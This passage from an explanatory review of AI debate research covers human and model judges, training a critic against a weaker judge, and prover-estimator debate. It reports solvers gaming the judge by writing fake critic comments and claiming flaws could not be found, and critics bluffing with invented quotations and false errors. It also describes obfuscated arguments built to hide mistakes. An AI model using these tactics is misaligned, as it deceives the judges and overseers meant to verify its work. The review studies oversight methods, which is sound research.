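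Rebuttals probably added nothing because the critic's first objection already gave the judge something specific to test. They also didn't reliably correct a mistaken critic. In one puzzle, a critic derived the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated the mistake.

This is weak evidence against long debates in general. In the earlier prime-counting example, the judge has nothing to check until about thirty rounds in, but a judge who can run through a short program by hand doesn't need that many rounds. Rebuttals might also become more useful if models were trained to use them better, which these experiments did not try.

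### People judging factual disputes

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which each debater must defend an assigned side. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns of at most 100 words each, and neither could concede. Participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

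In one debate about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s, the debater defending the true statement cited a 1973 ban on supersonic flights over the United States. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who has heard of Concorde can quickly tell who is right, but others have to guess which debater is more reliable.

In the basic debate condition, 92 of the 507 participants judged alone. Before the debate, 38 of them chose the true statement (41.3%), and afterwards 53 did (57.6%, *p* = .028). Nineteen people corrected a wrong choice and four gave up a right one. Initial accuracy was low partly because about half of the participants held a false belief about the wider topic and the false statements were written to fit that belief. With a sample this small, though, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

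Two other groups went through the same steps before starting a discussion, so their answers can be included. Altogether, 324 people judged a dispute before and after a debate, and the share who were right rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the headline figure but better supported, since 58 people switched from a wrong answer to a right one and only 25 switched the other way.

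For comparison, 80 people talked to a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The consultant changed more minds than the debate did, 34 out of 80 compared with 23 out of 92, but people switched to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The consultant had to defend the false statement half of the time, so the result is weak evidence about consultants who defend their own answers, as in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

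The answer key may also contain errors, because no expert verified the statements. The statement marked true about supersonic flight describes the ban as constraining an existing market, but the debater defending it said Concorde first entered commercial service in 1976, three years after the ban.

### Whether a corrected belief carries over

A judge who understands why a belief was wrong should do better on related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people, who answered one question, read the debate about it, and then answered another question on the same topic. After the debate on the supersonic ban, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

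Accuracy was 50.56% on the first question and 58.43% on the second. This doesn't establish the transferable benefit that Carro and colleagues describe. After correction for multiple tests, the second figure was not significantly different from guessing (*p* = 1.0), and its 95% interval ran from 49% to 67%. The two figures also come from different questions, so part of the difference may be due to some questions being easier.

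They also argue that accuracy was nearly the same whether the final question was the one debated or a related one. But the interval for that difference ran from −15 to +13 points, which is consistent with full transfer or none at all. If the true accuracy on related questions were 58%, a study would need about 270 people, three times as many, to have a good chance of distinguishing that from guessing.

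### Model judges on the same disputes

Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates. The table shows the models' accuracy when they had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
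| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.40% | 62.80% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.20% | 58.60% | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.30% | 47.50% | < .01 |

The paper's title is too broad, because GPT-5.2 gained. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six points, but this could be chance. It lost slightly more with a single consultant, falling from 84.38% to 76.56%.

The small models' losses seem related more to the order of the arguments than to their content. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order in the condition where the researchers compared the two orders.

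The judge models already knew most of the answers, so the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or a false belief about the wider topic. Debate usually helped judges with true beliefs, but its effect on judges with false beliefs varied. In the false-belief group, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons, so these results may reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

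### Votes, discussions and minorities

To study voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their human judges into groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority choice was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains have *p* = .028, but these tests compare votes before and after a debate, so they are further evidence that debate helps, not that voting does. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 65% of the time by majority vote, so voting itself probably added little.

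Talking in small groups after the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, though they became more confident. Confidence was still informative after the debate itself, when judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time.

Judges on panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4 copies tended to follow the majority. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed in 53.8% of cases, and the share of panels with the right answer fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

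Minority judges assigned the true belief abandoned the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while those assigned the false belief switched to the right answer in 17.7%. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, which would undermine the claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the difference between these rates was not statistically significant, and some judges may have followed their assigned belief more closely than others.

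In panels that mixed five models, discussion instead raised accuracy. With seven judges the gain was statistically clear, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the gain may not come from the different models alone. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference in any format.

### Earlier experiments with hidden text

The larger gains that Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 came from judges who saw the disputed story only through verified quotations. In a debate, each side has a reason to quote passages the other has left out, while a single consultant has a reason to quote only those that support its answer. The judge of a debate therefore reads more of the relevant text.

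Debate doesn't always help judges who can't see the text, though. Carro and colleagues note that short debates had failed to help people in two 2022 experiments with the same collection of stories. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that when judges could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer directly.

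Selecting evidence is still useful in practice. Someone approving a large change to a program may not have time to read all of it, and a critic that points to the right ten lines gives them most of what they need to decide. But the quotations have to be genuine. Participants in the study by Carro and colleagues had no such guarantee, and a debater assigned the false statement could invent supporting facts.

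Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already have firm views, and separated judges by their prior beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than one-sided advice in that study too, although people gained less from it and started from a higher accuracy. Model judges given human-like personas did better than both people and models without personas. Together, the two studies suggest that debate can help people with weak or strong prior beliefs, though measuring that benefit required a reference answer in both studies.

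### Reconciling the two 2026 studies

Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped several model judges considerably, while Carro and colleagues found little benefit for most of theirs. The difference probably comes more from the setup than from the judges.

In the programming and puzzle tasks, a judge could test an objection using only the problem and the solution. In the factual disputes, judges had nothing to check claims against, so a judge who read that Concorde entered service in 1976 either knew this already or had to take the debater's word for it.

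Assigning sides also keeps the judge from learning the debaters' own opinions. A critic that is free to agree reveals its opinion, and those opinions were right 76% to 91% of the time, so a judge could gain a lot by following them. When one side must always defend the false statement, the judge learns nothing from the debaters' disagreement, and only their arguments can help. Claude Opus 4.5 might have known most of the answers, but its debaters were not allowed to say so. Carro and colleagues did not measure how well it could classify the statements, so their results can't test whether a critic has to be better than the judge.

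The models' high starting accuracy explains much of the contrast with people. In the basic debate condition, people kept 89% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. A judge that started at 85.3% accuracy and kept and corrected answers at the same rates would end at about 81.5%, so debate would appear to have harmed it. Claude Sonnet 4 also kept 89% of its right answers. It corrected only 18% of its wrong ones, but there were just 28 of them, so the difference from people may be due to chance. GPT-5.2 kept 99% and corrected 43%.

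The comparison is imperfect. Some of the people's right choices were lucky guesses, which are easier to give up, and the questions a strong model gets wrong may be unusually hard. Still, a fall in accuracy after a debate doesn't show that a model is worse than a person at judging arguments. To show that, Carro and colleagues would need to compare people and models that start with the same accuracy on the same questions. Instructing a model to hold a false belief is a poor substitute for finding questions it doesn't know.

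## Training with a critic before a weaker judge

A critic may help a judge at first but stop helping when training rewards models for winning that judge's approval. The answering model can learn to persuade the judge without solving the problem, and the critic can learn to persuade the judge without finding a real fault. In *RLAC*, an external checker settles each objection, but many tasks have no reliable checker. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic still improves training when the only judge is a weaker model. It did, but only after they limited how much the critic could write.

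Earlier training experiments mostly tested whether judges become more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points after models trained to win debates, with no such gain after a single consultant trained to persuade. Kenton and colleagues ask instead whether the answers improve.

### One model in two roles

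A solver writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and a critic writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is right. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the solver and the critic with different instructions. In either role it can reason before it writes, but the other player and the judge don't see that reasoning.

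The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen throughout training. It solves about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. If *r* is the share of votes for the solver,

solver's reward = *r*, and critic's reward = 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If a better critique of the same solution reduces the accepting votes to three, the solver gets 0.375 and the critic 0.625. To train the critic, the procedure samples several critiques of one solution and pushes the model towards those that score well. To train the solver, it does the same with several solutions to one problem.

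The problems have reference answers, but the judge never sees them and they don't affect these rewards. Kenton and colleagues use the answers to measure what the training achieved and to provide a verifiable reward in a comparison run, which gives a rough ceiling for what training with a judge could achieve. In a third kind of run, the solver trains with the same judge but no critic.

### How to tell that the judge is being fooled

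A rising reward could mean that the solver is getting better at mathematics or at persuasion. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two by tracking the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FN the right ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and TN the wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

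Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right both early and late in training, but learns in between to make its wrong solutions more convincing.

| Stage | TP | FN | FP | TN | Solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 75% | 90% | 0.73 |
| Late | 74 | 1 | 20 | 5 | 94% | 79% | 0.34 |

The solver's reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94 although it hasn't become better at mathematics. The judge's accuracy falls only modestly, since most solutions are right and the judge accepts nearly all of them. The MCC falls by more than half because the judge now rejects only a fifth of the wrong solutions.

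In broad terms, the reward kept rising in the real runs without a critic, while the MCC fell steadily and the solver's accuracy rose and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Learning to fool the judge may also be easier than learning mathematics, because a trick that works on the judge can work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. In line with this, rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than verifiable rewards did. Training on a fifth of the problems also made the reward hacking start sooner.

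### The peak, and staying there

The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with verifiable rewards. Using the unrounded figures, the share of the gap that the critic closed is

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%.

This percentage is imprecise because it divides one small difference by another. If the true peak with a critic were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the critic would have closed only 23% of the gap. The ceiling also comes from a single run, while there were four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic raises the peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

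They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. This seems right, because on a task without reference answers a developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall. The developer can't tell from the reward when to stop training, so a high peak is of little use if accuracy then declines.

A developer could have experts mark a sample of answers from time to time. About 200 answers from each of two stages would usually be enough to detect a fall from 73% to 60%. Finding the peak would be much harder, because distinguishing 75% from 72% would take about 3,400 answers from each stage. For some tasks, the experts might not be able to mark the answers at all.

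Some of the stability may come from slower training, since a solver that learns more slowly would also take longer to start exploiting the judge. When training with a critic, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value, and used only half of each batch to train the solver. They don't report a run without a critic at the lower rate. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the solver with a critic reached a higher peak and behaved differently late in training.

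### What the solver learned without a critic

Without a critic, the solver learned to fill its solutions with comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions had such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the solver's steps.

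In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. How many typing orders are possible after lunch? The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. Any combination of the first seven letters might still be on the pile, so it answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

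The solution continued with the claim that "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the name for the critic, but this run had no critic. The judge accepted the answer and called the reasoning sound.

With a critic, the solver didn't develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic's best objections were short and specific. In one case, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and got about 15.86. Its method required a cubic equation to have three positive solutions, but the condition it had checked was necessary but not sufficient for this. The critic correctly pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at the solver's chosen value, and the judge rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97.

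### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can fool the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary of the work that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They think that, at least with current models, a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

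To fix this, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for going over. The solver's training looked similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

A word limit also restricts honest criticism. Explaining a subtle error may take more than 150 words, and a solver could learn to make errors of that kind. A developer without reference answers could more easily notice a critic that won every time than one that missed subtle errors because it had no room to explain them.

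Even within the limits, the critic often behaved poorly. Early in training it frequently conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Its standard instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it learned to follow its reward, which came only from votes against the solver. It behaved the same way when instructed to make the strongest case against the solution. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, while others were complaints about the problem's wording, such as whether its numbers were real or complex.

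The critic behaved worst before a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

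Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the truth. In their view, a solver facing such attacks must write an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

This defence overlooks that the solver and the critic are the same model. Developers can discard the critic's text, but they still deploy weights trained with rewards for bluffing. Kenton and colleagues themselves warn that a model rewarded for misbehaviour in training may misbehave more generally, and they want debate to prevent this. Rewarding the critic's inventions could have the same effect, which they didn't test for. Separate models would avoid the problem but double the memory required.

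### How a misleading critic can still improve the solver

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy rose even though the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. This is possible because the solver learns from differences in reward, which depend on how much more often the judge accepts right solutions than wrong ones.

Suppose that 70% of the solutions are right and that the critic affects the judge as follows.

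| Critic | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's gain from being right | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 72.5% |
| Bluffs, but also finds real faults | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 59.0% |
| Wins almost every time | 2% | 2% | 0 | 30.8% |

The bluffing critic makes the judge less accurate but doubles the solver's incentive to be right. The critic that wins almost every time removes that incentive, which is consistent with the collapse Kenton and colleagues saw without word limits. Here the MCC tracks the incentive better than accuracy does, and it rises slightly from 0.23 to 0.28 when the bluffing critic is added.

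So training can make the solver more accurate even when the judge is misled, which means that a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the judge is judging well. But if the critic gradually gets better at misleading the judge, training could move from the second row to the third.

Kenton and colleagues attribute their better result partly to harder problems. Wells and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3-30B, that could already solve most of its problems, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think the easy problems led to this limit. Their own models were also more capable. Because the studies differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show why only one judge remained reliable.

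### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

With the weakened judge, the solver did worst alone, better with a critic, and best when it could also answer the critique. The judge's MCC followed the same order. With both critique and rebuttal, the solver came close to the accuracy it had reached with the standard judge and a single critique. A rebuttal added nothing with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

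Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found that rebuttals made no difference. Rebuttals may be more useful after training because the critic has learned to bluff and its bluffs need to be exposed. Still, the solver argued poorly in its rebuttals, responding with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it gave wrong answers, but it sometimes failed to hide them, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in the solution. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, eventually reaching about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. This happened with and without a critic, but peak accuracy was again higher and the judge more reliable with one.

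They then told the critic to mislead the weakened judge as well. This critic kept inventing arithmetic errors despite training, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The solver still improved about as much as it had with an ordinary critic.

These results are encouraging about how a model responds to instructions, but they provide little evidence about a model with a hidden aim of its own. The solver ignored its instructions because a right answer was the easier way to win votes. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and point out that two models that already aimed to deceive the judge could cooperate instead of exposing each other.

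### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Several simpler methods failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than before. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply. Neither allowing the debate to end in a draw nor using a frozen critic did better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train alongside the solver, though they describe the draw and frozen-critic experiments as preliminary and give few details.

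Gould and colleagues, at the research group Arcadia Alignment, reached a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They imitated training by selecting from many samples, without training any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, used each exchange to estimate the probability that the solution was right. Picking the highest-scoring of ten solutions imitates a solver trained to score well with the judge, and picking the harshest of ten critiques imitates a trained critic.

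The 28 problems covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, selecting solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic reversed this effect. But picking the harshest critique instead of a typical one made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three subjects. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

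The group does not take this as evidence that training a critic is useless. With so few problems, a small benefit could easily go unnoticed, and the problems may have been too easy to need a stronger critic. The debaters also had their private reasoning switched off, so a critic often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it.

One programming problem suggests what a stronger critic can add. The program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a tree. A weak critic tried several small cases and found no mistake. A strong critic tried a centre with two neighbours and said that the program gave 6 when the answer should be 4. The judge then rejected the program with near certainty. The program was wrong, but the critic's answer of 4 was also wrong. The correct answer is 5, because reaching the first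 neighbour takes one move, returning to the centre takes another, and reaching the second neighbour from there takes three more on average.

The two studies may disagree because selection is a weaker test than training. A solver trained over thousands of problems can learn what a frozen critic always misses, much as program writers in the earlier experiments learned to avoid a fixed critic's tests, while a solver that picks the best of ten answers to one problem can't carry a trick over to the next. If so, continuing to train the critic would be more useful the longer the solver trains, but neither study tested this explanation.

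This judge also seems to limit what the critic can learn. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic showed no clear improvement after about the first quarter of training. They then froze the solver and trained the critic with reference answers. The critic learned well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. It could therefore recognise more errors than it could get the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too unlikely to change its verdict.

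### Only final answers were scored

These experiments score only the solver's final answer, so a solution whose errors cancel out still counts as a success.

This also weakens the case for debate. In the original argument, a judge only has to check the one step that the critic disputes. Here the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and it may be right even if that step is wrong. Once the critic has exposed a real flaw, the judge can't rely on the solution and may have to work out the answer itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder than recognising an error.

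They also did not challenge the solver after training. When training includes a rebuttal, the solver has to defend its first answer whether or not the critic is right. It gets more reward if the judge believes the defence, and never gets any for changing its mind. Such training might raise the solver's hold rate and lower its yield rate, as training only to resist persuasion did in the work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, but they did not measure either rate here.

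Kenton and colleagues show that a critic can keep the training signal robust for longer. This doesn't make each answer robust, since even at the peak a quarter of the answers were wrong. All the problems were mathematical, and persuasive nonsense may be much harder to distinguish from a good argument on questions of taste or judgment.

### Arguments too long to refute

With more capable models, a critic may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes described this problem in a 2020 post after experiments with human debaters. *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, reports that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and that the researchers had no solution.

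Prime numbers provide an example. A critic can refute the claim that 221 is prime by naming its factors, 13 and 17. But suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know this is false, but neither knows which range contains a factor, so the honest debater doesn't know which one to dispute.

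In the prime-counting debate from 2018, Bob could always pick a half with a false count, but here the critic can only guess which claim is false. If one of ten claims is false in every round, a critic who guesses through six rounds finds the mistake once in a million debates, so the dishonest debater almost always wins.

Writing out the whole argument would avoid the guessing, but this is often impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write in a form that people can check. Splitting it into parts lets the judge look at only a few of them, but this also lets a debater hide the error.

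Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the critic has to do. A prover splits its claim into smaller ones. The critic, now called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to choose one to attack. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too low or too high. The debate continues on that claim, and a person judges the final one. Leaving aside a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward in a round is

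direction × (outcome − estimator's probability),

where direction is 1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the outcome is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false.

In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can assign probabilities on the basis that exactly one of the ten claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is then 90% likely to be true, although the prover's overall claim is certainly false. If the prover picks a claim at random and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. These average to zero, so the prover no longer gains by hiding a mistake that it can't find itself.

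### What the estimator can and can't do

An estimator can also cast doubt on an honest prover's good argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an argument to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of overturning the majority is at most 4%, four times the chance for any one study, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps is far less stable, because a doubt of 0.1% about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

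If an honest prover can find a stable argument whose parts it can answer, it can expect a positive reward whatever the estimator does. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator can keep the prover's average gain small, even when the argument is unstable. When the protocol errs, it therefore tends to reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use this protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

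Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's, but this holds only if each claim has few parts. Their bound includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of parts. The factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator another way.

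The first attempt to do that failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main run, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach a model, and say that larger models alone would not fix it. Their evidence for this is thin, because training barely changed the prover and even the largest model was trained for only about 120 iterations. They don't regard the result as refuting the theory. They kept the debates short and did not plant any hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test the problem that the protocol is meant to solve.
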